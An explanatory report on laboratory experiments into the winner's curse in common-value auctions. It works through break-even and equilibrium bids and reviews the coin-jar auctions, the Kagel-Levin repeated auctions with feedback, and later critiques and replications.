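# Laboratory experiments on the winner's curse and whether bidders learn to avoid it

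## How a common-value auction works and how a rational bidder corrects for winning

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value when the bids go in. The usual example is a lease to drill for oil under the seabed. Any company would sell the oil at the same market price, but before drilling each has only its own geologists' estimate to go on. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid the most and win, and if it paid close to that estimate, it probably paid too much. The winner's curse is the systematic loss, or shortfall in profit, of winners who did not allow for this. Since 1983 researchers have run common-value auctions for real money, with students and with professional bidders, to measure how large bidders' mistakes are and whether they learn to do better.

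Economists contrast this kind of auction with the private-value auction, in which each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to her but not what it is worth to the others. Most real sales mix the two. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, gives the example of an oil painting, which a buyer may want both for her own pleasure and as an investment whose resale price would be the same for anyone. One way to tell the two elements apart is to ask whether a bidder would change her valuation if she saw a rival's notes. She would not if she wanted the item purely for her own pleasure, but a company bidding for an oil lease would probably revise its estimate if it learned a competitor's seismic results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020) uses the oil-lease case as the basis for its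 account of common values.

Auction theorists call a bidder's private estimate of the common value a signal. Signals are right on average, but any one signal is usually too high or too low.

Many of the experiments use first-price sealed bids. Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays what she bid. Even with private values, a bidder must weigh the larger profit from winning with a lower bid against the smaller chance of winning. With common values, she must also work out what the item is worth, and the right answer depends on whether she wins. Wilson (2020), in his economics Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, describes how a bidder in an open ascending auction watches the others drop out, gradually discovers that her own estimate was extreme, and lowers her limit. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can't make this correction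 during the auction, so she has to do all the reasoning before she bids.

### Why the highest of several fair estimates is too high

Suppose that a lease is worth $100 million and that four companies estimate its value at $80, $95, $105 and $120 million. The estimates average exactly $100 million, but the company with the highest estimate wins the auction, and its estimate is $20 million too high. Even if every company cautiously bids 10% below its estimate, the winner pays $108 million and loses $8 million.

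The Academy's paper uses an example with two bidders, each with a signal equal to the true value plus an error that averages zero. Before the auction, a bidder's best guess of the value is her own signal. If the bidder with the higher signal always bids more, a bidder who wins learns that her rival's signal was lower than hers, and she should lower her estimate. Both signals may have been too low, but she can't know this, and on average the winner's signal is too high.

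A company that audits its own forecasts can easily miss the winner's curse. Its estimates may be right on average across all the tracts it bid on but too high on the tracts it bought, because it is more likely to win a tract when it overestimates the value. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) confirmed this pattern with a model and showed that it holds well beyond oil and gas sales.

A bid has consequences only if it wins, so a bidder should choose it as though she already knew it would win. According to the teaching site EconPort, this means she should treat her own estimate as the highest and discount it accordingly. Economists call this contingent reasoning, which means working out what would be true if some future event, here winning, happened.

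The idea came out of the oil industry. Ed Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico lease sale in the early 1960s and was then short of money for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a way to avoid a repeat, and Bill Campbell and Bob Clapp designed a computer simulation of bidding. Capen took over Campbell's work in 1965, and in 1971 the three engineers published "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", attributing the industry's poor returns in the Gulf to winners who had overestimated their tracts.

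The term they introduced now has more than one meaning. Many economists, especially theorists, use "winner's curse" for the gap between a bidder's own estimate and what the item is worth on average if she wins, even when she fully allows for that gap. Kagel regrets this usage, and this report keeps the older sense, in which the curse is the failure to make the correction, together with the money lost through it. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes a severe version, in which the winner pays more than the item is worth, from a milder one, in which she makes a smaller profit than she expected. Both count as the curse here. A bidder who corrects properly suffers neither, although when she wins, her estimate is just as likely to have been too high.

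### The standard laboratory design

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether bidders make the correction. A researcher can look up the bids for an oil lease and, years later, how much oil it held, but rarely the estimates behind the bids. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes a design in which the experimenters control all of these, and much of the later work on sealed bids relies on that design.

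For each auction, the experimenters draw a value, x₀, at random from a known range in which every value is equally likely. They then give each of the n bidders her own signal, x, drawn at random from between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. Bidders know n and ε (epsilon, the largest error a signal can contain), but not x₀. The highest bidder earns x₀ minus her bid, which may be negative, and the others earn nothing. The experimenters subtract losses from the cash each participant starts with, and anyone whose balance drops below zero has to stop bidding. After every round, participants see all the bids and the signals behind them, the true value, and the winner's profit or loss, which is far more feedback than an oil company gets.

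Suppose the range is $50 to $250 and ε = $12. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) uses these figures in a version of the design where bidders compete to supply an item rather than buy one. If the item is worth $150, all signals lie between $138 and $162. Conversely, a bidder with a signal of $150 knows that the item is worth between $138 and $162. Every amount in between is equally likely as far as she can tell, so her best guess, before she thinks about winning, is $150.

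This simple picture holds for signals between $62 and $238. Nearer the ends of the range, a bidder knows more. With a signal of $55, for instance, she can rule out any value below $50. Kagel and Levin analyze only the middle region, where most of the observations fall, and the formulas below apply there.

### The break-even bid

The break-even bid is the expected value of the prize given that one's own signal is the highest. Its formula follows from the average position of the highest signal. When n signals fall at random on an interval of length 2ε, they divide it on average into n + 1 gaps of equal length, so that each gap measures 2ε/(n + 1). The highest signal lies one gap below the top of the interval, on average at

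x₀ + ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = x₀ + ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The highest signal thus exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. A bidder needs the converse: given that her signal x is the highest, how far below it does the value lie? In the middle region the distance is the same, because every value was equally likely to begin with. For any candidate value x₀, the chance that all n − 1 rivals drew signals below x is ((x − x₀ + ε)/2ε)ⁿ⁻¹. The lower the candidate, the greater that chance, and weighting all the candidates between x − ε and x + ε in this way gives an average of

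x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is the break-even bid. Winning bids above it lose money on average.

The correction is 60% of ε with four bidders and 75% with seven, or $7.20 and $9.00 in the example with ε = $12. If all the bidders bid their own signals, the winner loses these same amounts per auction on average. The losses arise because each bidder bids what the item is worth on the evidence she has, without accounting for the evidence that winning would add.

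The correction is proportional to ε, so it matters most where estimates are poor. Wilson, who consulted on offshore leases throughout the 1970s, recalls the "extreme imprecision" of bidders' estimates. Thaler, citing the engineers' 1971 article, reports that the highest bid by a serious competitor on a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. Estimates that far apart call for drastic corrections. According to AAPG Explorer, Atlantic's rule was to bid only about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth, adjusted up or down for the competition and the uncertainty.

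The formula assumes that the bidder with the highest signal wins. In practice, a reckless bidder with a middling signal sometimes outbids everyone. Kagel and Levin note that the break-even bid is still a useful benchmark in such cases. If a bidder's rivals all bid above their own break-even figures, she too will lose money on average by bidding above hers, even if bids are unrelated to signals.

In an offer auction, bidders compete to supply something of unknown cost, and the lowest bid wins. The winner tends to be the bidder who most underestimated the cost, so the break-even bid is above her estimate rather than below it, at x + ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

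### The equilibrium bid

A bidder who always bids the break-even amount earns nothing on average, so she has reason to bid less. If she bids slightly less, she will lose some auctions she would have won, but on average those would have earned her nothing, and she makes a profit on the ones she still wins. Her rivals can reason in the same way, so how far each bidder lowers her bid depends on what she expects the others to do.

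Economists settle the matter by looking for an equilibrium bid: the bid that is best for a risk-neutral bidder, one who cares only about her average profit, when all the others bid by the same rule. Wilson was the first to work out such a rule for common values. The Academy's paper credits his article of 1969, while Kagel and Levin date the solution for first-price sealed bids to a second article in 1977. In the laboratory design it takes the form

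x − ε + Y, where Y = [2ε/(n + 1)] × exp[−(n/2ε)(x − x_min − ε)]

and x_min is the bottom of the range from which the experimenters draw the value.

The term Y is a small upward adjustment for signals near the bottom of the range. Bidders with very low signals know that the item cannot be worth less than x_min, so they shade their bids less, and a bidder just above them has to bid a little more to stay ahead. Y shrinks quickly as the signal rises. With four bidders, ε = $12 and a range that starts at $50, Y is $4.80 for a signal of $62, 65 cents for a signal of $74 and 9 cents for a signal of $86. Over most of the range Y is less than a cent, so the equilibrium bid is practically x − ε, or the signal minus $12.

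A bidder who bids x − ε cannot lose money, whatever the others do, because the item is never worth less than that. Kagel and Levin's participants did not have to calculate this amount, since they received the lowest and highest possible values of the item along with their signal. The lowest value is x − ε, which differs from the equilibrium bid only by Y.

Bid shading (bidding below one's own estimate) therefore has two parts in this design, which add up to ε. The first, ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), corrects for selection and brings the bidder down to the break-even point. The second, 2ε/(n + 1), is profit. With four bidders and ε = $12, a bidder with a signal of $150 subtracts $7.20 to reach $142.80, then another $4.80 to reach the equilibrium bid of $138. If everyone bids this way, the winner earns $4.80 on average. With seven bidders, the two parts are $9.00 and $3.00, so the winner earns $3.00 on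 average. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of bidders.

| Bidders | Break-even bid on a signal of $150 | Equilibrium bid on a signal of $150 | Winner's average loss if all bid their signals | Winner's average profit if all bid the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $146.00 | $138.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| 4 | $142.80 | $138.00 | $7.20 | $4.80 |
| 7 | $141.00 | $138.00 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
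| 20 | $139.14 | $138.00 | $10.86 | $1.14 |

These profits are long-run averages, and results from a short series of auctions will differ from them by chance. Experimenters therefore usually calculate what equilibrium bidding would have earned on the values and signals actually drawn. In one session with ε = $12, Dyer and colleagues calculated $5.08 for auctions with four bidders and $3.97 for auctions with seven, compared with theoretical averages of $4.80 and $3.00.

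A bid between the two benchmarks, such as $140 on a signal of $150 with four bidders, still makes money on average, but less than it could. The break-even bid is the firmer standard for judging a bidder, because a winner who bids above it loses money on average whatever her attitude to risk. The equilibrium bid assumes risk neutrality, and Dyer and colleagues point out that risk aversion could raise or lower it. Bidders can also shade too much. After Atlantic's expensive sale, its geologists lowered their estimates of success, its geophysicists shrank the targets, and Campbell's group took off another 30% or so, each without knowing about the others, and the company bought nothing at the next sale.

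In this design, rivals' overbidding does not justify overbidding in response. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"*, calculate that the most profitable reply to rivals who naively bid their own signals is still x − ε. The same algebra gives the same answer for rivals who all shade by some fixed amount between zero and ε. A bidder in the middle region therefore does not need to guess how sophisticated the others are.

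A bidder who corrects for winning but faces three naive rivals wins only when her signal is more than $12 above the best of theirs. This happens in about one auction in 64, compared with one in four if all four bidders followed the equilibrium strategy. When she wins, she earns $2.40 on average. The naive bidders win nearly all the auctions and bear every loss.

### How the number of rivals changes the bid

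More competition gives a bidder one reason to bid higher and another to bid lower. With more rivals, a low bid is less likely to win, so the bidder may have to bid higher and accept a thinner profit. But the highest of seven estimates is a worse overestimate than the highest of four, which is a reason to bid lower. Thaler quotes a joke from the engineers' article that a man who wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine, but should feel ill if he wins against 50.

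In the laboratory design, these two effects cancel almost exactly. When n rises from four to seven, the correction for selection grows by $1.80 and the profit margin shrinks by $1.80, so the equilibrium bid stays at x − $12 even though the break-even bid falls. Only the Y term in the equilibrium bid depends on n. It shrinks as n rises, so equilibrium bids fall very slightly near the bottom of the range and do not change elsewhere.

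Crawford and Iriberri's derivation shows why. Suppose all four bidders bid their signal minus $12, and one of them considers adding a dollar.

- The dollar is wasted whenever she would have won anyway. That happens in one auction in four, so it costs her 25 cents on average.
- The dollar helps only if the best rival signal was less than a dollar above her own, and the chance of that is about one in 24. In such a near-tie the item is worth on average $6 more than her bid, so the gain is also 25 cents.

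With seven bidders, she would have won without the extra dollar only one time in seven, so it costs her about 14 cents on average. The chance of a near-tie with the best rival is still one in 24, because having more rivals makes it more likely that one is close to her but also that another is well ahead. But a tie for the highest of seven signals implies a lower value than a tie for the highest of four. The item is now worth only $3.43 more than her bid on average, so the expected gain is also about 14 cents. In general, the margin in a tie is 2ε/n, and the chance of a near-tie relative to the chance of winning is n/2ε for each dollar. Their product is one for any n, so raising her bid by a dollar brings no net gain.

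The cancellation depends on the evenly spread signals and need not occur with other kinds of error. It is useful to experimenters because adding bidders worsens the selection problem but leaves the correct bid unchanged. If participants raise their bids when the group grows from four to seven, they are responding to the added competition and neglecting what beating six rivals instead of three implies about their own signal.

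## Jars of coins auctioned to business students

The oil engineers had argued from theory and their own company's results, and nobody tested their idea under controlled conditions for more than a decade. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, then tested it by auctioning jars of coins and paper clips to 419 MBA students in 12 microeconomics classes at Boston University. Every jar was worth $8.00, and the average winning bid was $10.01.

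### Four auctions without feedback

Each class took part in four sealed-bid auctions, one for each of these lots: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips that the experimenters valued at four cents apiece, and 400 small ones that they valued at two cents apiece. Each lot was worth $8, but the students did not know this. They bid for the lot's value rather than the objects themselves, so a winner who had bid $7 would receive $1.

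Along with each bid, the students wrote down their best estimate of the value and a range they were 90% sure contained it. The student with the closest estimate in each auction won $2. The students did not learn any results until they had finished all parts of the experiment.

Each student received an information sheet that gave the number of bidders in her group, which could be any even number from 4 to 26, and stressed that she was competing only against them, not the whole class. Group size changed from one auction to the next. Twelve classes with four auctions each gave 48 combinations of object and group size. Bazerman and Samuelson arranged these so that no object was systematically paired with large groups.

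The experimenters calculated the average winning bid over every possible group of the stated size in each class, without actually dividing the classes into groups. In a class of 35 with a group size of four, the highest bidder belongs to 4 in 35 of the possible groups and wins in all of them. The second-highest bidder wins in the groups that include him but not the highest bidder, and so on. This method removes the luck of who happens to sit in which group, but the losses are averages over hypothetical groups. Bazerman and Samuelson do not report how they settled up with students who had bid too much.

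### How winners overpaid when most estimates were too low

The students' estimates averaged $5.13, which was $2.87 below the objects' value, but the average winning bid was $2.01 above it. This can happen because the highest bidder wins, however low the average estimate is.

Suppose ten students estimate the value of a jar containing $8.00 in coins at $2.00, $2.50, $3.00, $3.50, $4.00, $4.50, $5.00, $6.00, $8.80 and $12.00. The average estimate is $5.13, and only two students overestimate the value. If everyone cautiously bids 80% of their estimate, the student who guessed $12.00 wins with a bid of $9.60 and loses $1.60. The eight low estimates don't prevent this loss, because those students bid far too little to win.

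The low estimates made the winner's curse harder to find, since overpaying required a bid well above what most of the class thought the jar was worth. Bazerman and Samuelson calculate that if the objects had been worth $5.13, the winners would have lost an average of $4.88 with the same bids. They assume that the underestimation was peculiar to this task. In the 2025 edition of *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and his new co-author Alex Imas link it to a dislike of risk. That could explain low bids but hardly explains low estimates, because the $2 prize rewarded only accuracy.

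Results also varied widely around the average loss. The winning bid was below $7 in 12 of the 48 auctions, between $7 and $8 in 10, between $8 and $9 in 3, and above $9 in 23. Winners therefore made money in 22 auctions and lost money in 26. In the median auction, the winner lost less than a dollar. For the overall mean to reach $10.01, the 23 highest winning bids must have averaged more than $12.50.

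### The effect of uncertainty and group size

Bazerman and Samuelson expected winners to lose more when the value was harder to judge and when there were more bidders, because both widen the gap between the highest estimate and the average one. They measured uncertainty about each object by the average width of the students' 90% ranges, which was $5.20 for the small paper clips, $5.40 for the pennies, $6.02 for the nickels and $6.58 for the large paper clips.

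They then ran regressions, which estimate how much a bid changes with one factor when the others stay the same. One regression used all 1,676 individual bids. Students bid 53 cents more for each extra dollar in their estimate of the value, and 3 cents less for each extra dollar in the width of their 90% range. Each additional bidder in the group lowered the bid by 0.9 cents, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero. At that rate, a student in a group of 26 would bid only 20 cents less than one in a group of 4.

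In a regression on the 48 average winning bids, by contrast, each additional bidder raised the winning bid by 18 cents, and each additional dollar of uncertainty raised it by $3.61. For an object of average uncertainty, the estimated winning bid is about $8 in a group of 4 and about $12 in a group of 26. With 15 bidders, it goes from $7.83 for the small paper clips to $12.81 for the large ones.

Kagel interprets the contrast between the two regressions as a sign that winners bid much more aggressively than other students. But winning bids could rise with group size without this. Even if group size did not affect how students bid, the highest of 26 bids would on average exceed the highest of 4, because a larger group is more likely to include a very high bid. Bazerman and Samuelson calculate that, to keep winning bids level, every student would have had to bid 18 cents less for each additional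 rival, about 20 times the reduction they actually made.

They conclude that uncertainty matters more than the number of bidders, since a 20% increase in uncertainty raises the winning bid by 43% and a 20% increase in bidders raises it by only 5%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The increase in uncertainty they consider, from $5.80 to $7.00, ends above the level for any of the four objects, whereas group sizes in the experiment varied more than sixfold. Over the ranges the students faced, uncertainty changed the winning bid by about $5 and group size changed it by about $4.

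The evidence on uncertainty is also weaker than 48 auctions would suggest, because there were only four objects and they differed in other ways. Students gave higher estimates for the objects they were less sure about (correlation 0.74). Winning bids correlated more strongly with the average estimate (0.45) than with uncertainty (0.36), but the regression of winning bids leaves out the estimates. Students may have bid high for the large paper clips partly because they thought the clips were worth more.

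Some of the printed statistics are also inconsistent with each other. The article reports a p-value below 0.005 for the effect of group size on winning bids, but its other figures for the same regression imply a p-value of nearly 0.1. It also reports that losses on the small paper clips begin at 13 bidders, but its equation gives 16. The direction of the group-size effect still holds, because it follows from the students' failure to adjust their bids.

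Bazerman and Samuelson consider the students' failure to bid less in larger groups a mistake, because the winner's overestimate grows with the number of rivals. But in the laboratory design with evenly spread signals, the equilibrium bid also hardly changes with the number of bidders. Whether a rational bidder would bid less for a jar of coins in a larger group depends on how people's estimates scatter around the truth, so ignoring group size is not necessarily irrational. The stronger evidence against the students is that they kept bidding at a level where the winners in large groups lost several dollars.

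### Wild bids and inexperienced bidders

Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that "a handful of grossly inflated bids" strongly influenced the average winning bid. Their averaging method gives such bids particular weight in large groups. In a class of 35, the highest bidder wins in 11% of the possible groups of 4 but in 74% of the possible groups of 26. If she bids $40 and the next student bids $10, her excess bid adds about $3.40 to the average winning bid in groups of 4 and about $22 in groups of 26. Five such bids out of 1,676 would be enough to produce the whole mean loss of $2.01 if they all fell in auctions with the largest groups.

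A few extreme auctions could have raised the mean, but more than half of the auctions ended above $8, so overpayment was not confined to those few. However, each student bid in four auctions, so one careless person per class could have affected them all. The experiment is good evidence that winners tended to overpay, but the figure of $2.01 is a poor guide to how much a typical winner lost.

Kagel expects many economists to object that the students were new to the problem and had no chance to discover their mistakes between auctions. In an ongoing market, losses would presumably teach reckless bidders restraint or drive them out. To address this objection, he and Levin ran repeated auctions with feedback and real losses.

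Each student bid in four auctions without seeing any results between them, so the jar auctions can't show whether bidders learn. The lack of feedback makes them more informative about people who have to act before seeing any results, and they come closer to that situation than the other main auction experiments do. The comparison is limited because the students were risking a few dollars in class on an unfamiliar problem, with little time to study it or take advice.

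The design also leaves the cause of the overbidding open. Bazerman and Samuelson believe that the students based their bids on their own estimates and overlooked what they could infer about those estimates from winning. They accept that a bidder may knowingly overpay because she enjoys winning, and the data cannot distinguish her from a bidder who has misunderstood the problem. There is also no break-even bid to compare the students' bids with, because they formed their estimates by looking at the objects. The experimenters therefore did not control the errors, which did not average zero. A student who knew that people tend to underestimate the value of such jars would have had good reason to adjust her own estimate upward before correcting for winning.

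Bazerman and Samuelson suggested a test that would have helped, in which the winner would see the other students' estimates and could then withdraw. A student who had merely failed to think about her rivals should withdraw, but the researchers suspected that many winners would be too confident in their own estimates to do so.

### Has anyone repeated the auction?

In 1988, Thaler suggested that teachers run the experiment themselves by auctioning a jar of coins to their class, then use the proceeds to buy lunch. He predicted that the average bid would be well below the jar's value and the winning bid above it. He has regularly used the demonstration in his talks since, though he adds that it needs enough bidders.

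Thaler and Imas write that for the 2025 edition they used Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, to replicate the "focal" experiments behind the original columns, and that they put the instructions and results online. In an interview for the Bloomberg podcast Masters in Business (*Transcript*, 2026), Imas describes the outcome as "Everything works." He also had his students rerun classic experiments in class for nearly a decade and never saw one fail.

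These statements do not establish that anyone reran the jar auction. Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an extract from the book, promises replications of "most of the major findings" and names the endowment effect (people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it), loss aversion, social preferences and the way people discount the future. Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), a summary of a talk by the two economists, reports that they replicated the main experiment of each chapter, but its examples do not include an auction. The chapter on the winner's curse also covers Samuelson and Bazerman's later problem about buying a company, which one person can answer alone, and that may be the experiment they repeated. The general success of the replications is encouraging for the field but does not confirm the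 $10.01 figure.

Better evidence comes from a Beijing experiment reported in *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making* (Fu, Grant and colleagues, 2025). The researchers auctioned jars of 200 coins, a mixture of one-yuan and one-tenth-yuan pieces, to 350 university students in groups of 6 or 12. A computer chose the mixture at random, and each student saw her own random sample of ten coins before bidding. The winner paid the second-highest bid. The students knew the odds, so the researchers could calculate what a sample implied about the jar and what a rational bidder would offer. When later asked for estimates, the students were right on average, whereas those in the Boston experiment guessed too low.

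Half of the sessions took place in Mandarin, the students' native language, and half in English. In the first auction, after a single practice round, 95% of the winners in the Mandarin sessions paid more than the jar was worth. Bids in those sessions averaged about 16 yuan above the equilibrium. The students who worked in English bid much lower, on average almost exactly at the equilibrium, but 68% of their winners still overpaid. As in Boston, the highest bidders lost money even though the group's bids were moderate on average. The difference between the languages disappeared in later auctions, when students could see earlier results, and about 85% of winners overpaid in both.

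Fu and colleagues paid out on one auction, chosen at random, and deducted any loss from the 50 yuan each student received for coming. They capped the deduction, which may have encouraged high bids because a student who overpaid badly did not bear the full loss.

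## Repeated auctions with known odds, profits and losses

John Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues gave bidders more chance to learn than the Boston students had, who bid for jars of coins without practice and saw no results until the end. They ran long series of auctions for real money, told bidders exactly how far a signal could be from the true value, and showed them the outcome of every round. Novices still lost money on average. People who came back for another session made a profit in small groups, but the profit disappeared in groups of six or seven.

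### How a session ran

Participants started with a cash balance, usually about $10 according to Thaler. Before bidding for money, they studied examples of how signals scatter around a true value and did a few practice auctions. After each round, everyone saw the true value and all the bids and signals, so even losing bidders could work out what their own bids would have earned.

Bidders who went bankrupt had to stop, and the others took their balances home in cash. Kagel explains that the experimenters often recruited more people than they needed for one auction, so that bankruptcies would not shrink the groups. They chose the bidders for each round at random or by a fixed rotation.

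### Novices

*First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) found a strong winner's curse among inexperienced bidders. Kagel reports that in the first nine auctions of eleven sessions, the winner lost $2.57 on average. Equilibrium bids on the same signals would have earned $1.90, so unlucky draws can't explain the losses. The winner made money in only 17% of the auctions.

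Most participants overbid. About 82% of winning bids and 59% of all bids were above the break-even bid. A few wild bids can't account for this pattern, though they could have produced much of the average loss in the jar auctions. Winners lost money on average in ten of the eleven sessions, and the loss was statistically significant in seven. Their average result ranged from a loss of $6.57 per auction in the worst session to a profit of $0.32 in the best, where equilibrium bidding would have earned $2.37. By the end of the sessions, which continued beyond the ninth auction, 41% of participants had gone bankrupt.

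These bidders had already seen full results from two or three practice auctions, so they had some experience with the problem. But a bidder wins only some of nine auctions, and most of the losses she sees are other people's. To learn from those, she has to realize that her own bids would often have done no better.

Average profits later became positive, though they stayed far below the equilibrium level. The 1989 article attributes the improvement to experience and to the bankruptcy of the worst overbidders. The improvement therefore reflects both learning and a change in who was bidding, and average profit alone does not show how much each contributed.

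### Losses return in larger groups

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986), Kagel and Levin studied people who had already taken part in at least one series of common-value auctions. The table compares their results with those of the novices. Equilibrium profit depends on the size of the signal errors and the number of bidders, so the profits in each column are best compared with the equilibrium figure below them.

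| | Novices, first nine auctions | Some experience, 3–4 bidders | Some experience, 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit per auction | −$2.57 | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Equilibrium profit on the same signals | $1.90 | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids above break-even | 82% | 19% | 54% |
| Auctions in which the highest signal won | 60% | 75% | 63% |

In the small groups, most winners bid below the break-even level and earned 58% of the equilibrium profit. The abstract of the 1986 article describes equilibrium models as accurate for groups of this size, which overstates their accuracy given this shortfall in profit. In the large groups, more than half of the winning bids were again too high.

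For the large groups, Thaler's column on the winner's curse instead reports a loss of $0.88 against an equilibrium profit of $4.68. Both sets of figures come from the same five series, which ranged from 11 to 26 auctions. Thaler's figures match an average that weights each series equally, while the 1986 averages weight each auction roughly equally. This difference also explains why Thaler puts profits in the small groups at 65% of the equilibrium level instead of 58%.

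Equilibrium profit fell by $2.66 between the small and large groups, so some fall in actual profit was unavoidable. But actual profit fell by $4.86. If bidders had shaded their bids by the same amount in both group sizes, actual and equilibrium profit should have fallen by about the same amount.

The extra fall could occur even if nobody raised their bids, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who bids rashly. But Kagel reports that regressions on individual bids, which avoid this problem, confirm that participants bid more when they had more rivals, although the equilibrium bid in this design hardly changes.

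Three of the series included auctions with both small and large groups. In two of them, profit fell from small to large groups by more than three times as much as it would have in equilibrium. In the third it fell by $3.94, almost exactly the equilibrium figure of $3.86, and winners still made money in the large groups.

### A habit that suited small groups

Kagel concludes that these bidders had learned something specific to their setting rather than a theory they could apply elsewhere. People can learn by trial and error how much to shade their bids without learning why. Suppose ε is $12 and bidders in groups of four have settled on bidding $8 below their signals. They make 80 cents per auction on average, so they have little reason to doubt the habit. If the same people move to groups of seven, the break-even correction rises from $7.20 to $9.00, and the habit loses them $1 per auction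 on average.

When the groups grew, Kagel and Levin's participants shaded their bids less, which was worse than continuing to shade by the same amount. The 1986 abstract describes them as sensitive to "the strategic considerations underlying the auction but not to item valuation considerations". In other words, they responded to the added competition but neglected selection.

Second-price auctions test the explanation more cleanly. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so she does not have to weigh a lower price against a smaller chance of winning. Her equilibrium bid is the expected value of the item if her signal ties for the highest. With ε = $12, this is $6.00 below her signal in a group of four and $8.57 below it in a group of seven, so bids should clearly fall as the group grows. Kagel, Levin and Ronald Harstad ran such auctions and found that bids did not change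 with group size. Thaler reports that winners earned 53% of the equilibrium profit in small groups and lost $2.15 per auction in large ones, where the equilibrium profit was $3.95.

Participants typically bid in small groups first and in large groups afterwards, and none of the large-group series in the 1986 experiment lasted more than 26 auctions. The results show that people did not immediately apply what they had learned in small groups to large ones, but not whether they would have adjusted with more time in large groups.

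Researchers also dispute whether experienced bidders in large groups lost money. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions: Comment*, object that Kagel and Levin did not test whether winning bids exceeded the break-even level by a statistically significant amount. They ran three kinds of test and found a "general absence of a significant winner's curse" in groups of either size. They accept that the large groups show limited evidence of one but consider the original conclusions greatly overstated. Kagel, Campbell and Levin (1999) replied in the same issue with *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions: Reply*.

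The 1986 figures support part of the objection. The average loss of 54 cents was smaller than its standard error of about 62 cents, and none of the five series had an average profit significantly different from zero. It is safer to conclude that winners in large groups roughly broke even. But equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82 per auction, and a shortfall of more than $5 is far too large to be chance. They suffered the winner's curse in the sense that their profits were systematically too low, even if the evidence that they lost money is weak. The objection doesn't apply to the novices, whose losses were much larger and more consistent.

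### Why announcing the lowest signal should help the seller

In some of the 1986 auctions, the experimenters announced the lowest signal to everyone before the bidding. If bidders are rational, such public information should raise the price on average.

Suppose again that there are four bidders, that ε is $12, and that one of them has a signal of $150. She plans her bid as though hers were the highest signal, so she estimates the value at $142.80 and expects the lowest signal to be about $135.60. If hers is really the second-highest, the value averages $147.60 and the lowest signal $140.40. The announced lowest signal is therefore $4.80 higher, on average, than she expected. If she still assumes that her own signal is the highest, her best estimate of the value is now the midpoint between the two signals. This averages $145.20, which is $2.40 more than her first estimate.

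On average, the bidder who actually holds the highest signal gets no such good news, but she still has to bid more because her rivals' bids are now closer to hers. This raises the price and, according to Kagel, cuts the winner's expected profit by about half.

The effect can reverse if the likely winner has neglected selection. Suppose the bidder with the highest signal, again $150, is about to bid $148 when the experimenters announce that the lowest signal is $135.60. No signal is more than $12 below the true value, so the item can't be worth more than $147.60. She can now see that she is certain to lose money if her bid wins. The announcement gives her the correction she failed to make herself, and she needs no contingent reasoning to use it.

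The announcement raised the seller's revenue in the small groups, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In the large groups, where Kagel and Levin had predicted an increase of $1.78 per auction, revenue fell by $1.79. Whether revenue rose or fell within the large groups depended on whether winners had been overbidding in the corresponding auctions without an announcement.

These results are evidence about bidders' beliefs as well as their bids. Learning something that a rational bidder would already have expected on average gives a bidder reason to lower her bid if she has overestimated the item's value, but not if she is deliberately paying more than it is worth to her in money. The fall in revenue therefore suggests that high bidders in large groups had overestimated the value, although it doesn't show why.

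But Cox and colleagues found an error in the prediction. Kagel and Levin assumed that the bidder with the lowest signal would bid exactly that amount and earn nothing. If the others bid as the 1986 formula says, she can do better by bidding more, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium. The announcement reveals everything she knows, while her rivals keep their signals secret. If she bids predictably, they can outbid her slightly whenever the item is worth it and let her win it when it isn't. In equilibrium, she would have to choose her bid partly at random. Cox and colleagues recommend announcing an additional, randomly drawn signal instead, which would leave all the bidders in the same position.

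The profitable deviation they found is small. With ε = $12, it earns the bidder with the lowest signal about 10 cents per auction in a group of four and less than half a cent in a group of seven. This doesn't establish that prices in a true equilibrium would be close to those in the 1986 formula, so the predicted increase of $1.78 still lacks a sound basis. Cox and colleagues mention a referee who thought a correct formula might even strengthen Kagel and Levin's conclusions about revenue. Announcing the lowest signal raised prices in small groups and lowered them in large ones, and these observed changes don't depend on any formula.

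### Were bidders gambling with the experimenters' money?

Robert Hansen and John Lott argued in 1991 that Kagel and Levin's participants may have overbid rationally, because they could not lose more than their cash balance. A bidder with $3 left who wins an item at $6 more than its value loses only $3, but she keeps the whole profit if she wins an item for less than its value. A bidder with little or no cash may therefore gain by bidding more than the equilibrium amount.

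Kagel and Levin replied the same year that their participants had too much cash for this to matter. They simulated auctions with four and seven bidders, ε = $30 and a balance of $4.50, and found that a bidder whose rivals followed the equilibrium strategy still could not gain by departing from it. Of the 50 participants in their experiments, 48 always had at least that much. A balance far below the largest possible loss is enough to remove the incentive to overbid, because a higher bid also reduces the bidder's profit in every auction she would have won anyway.

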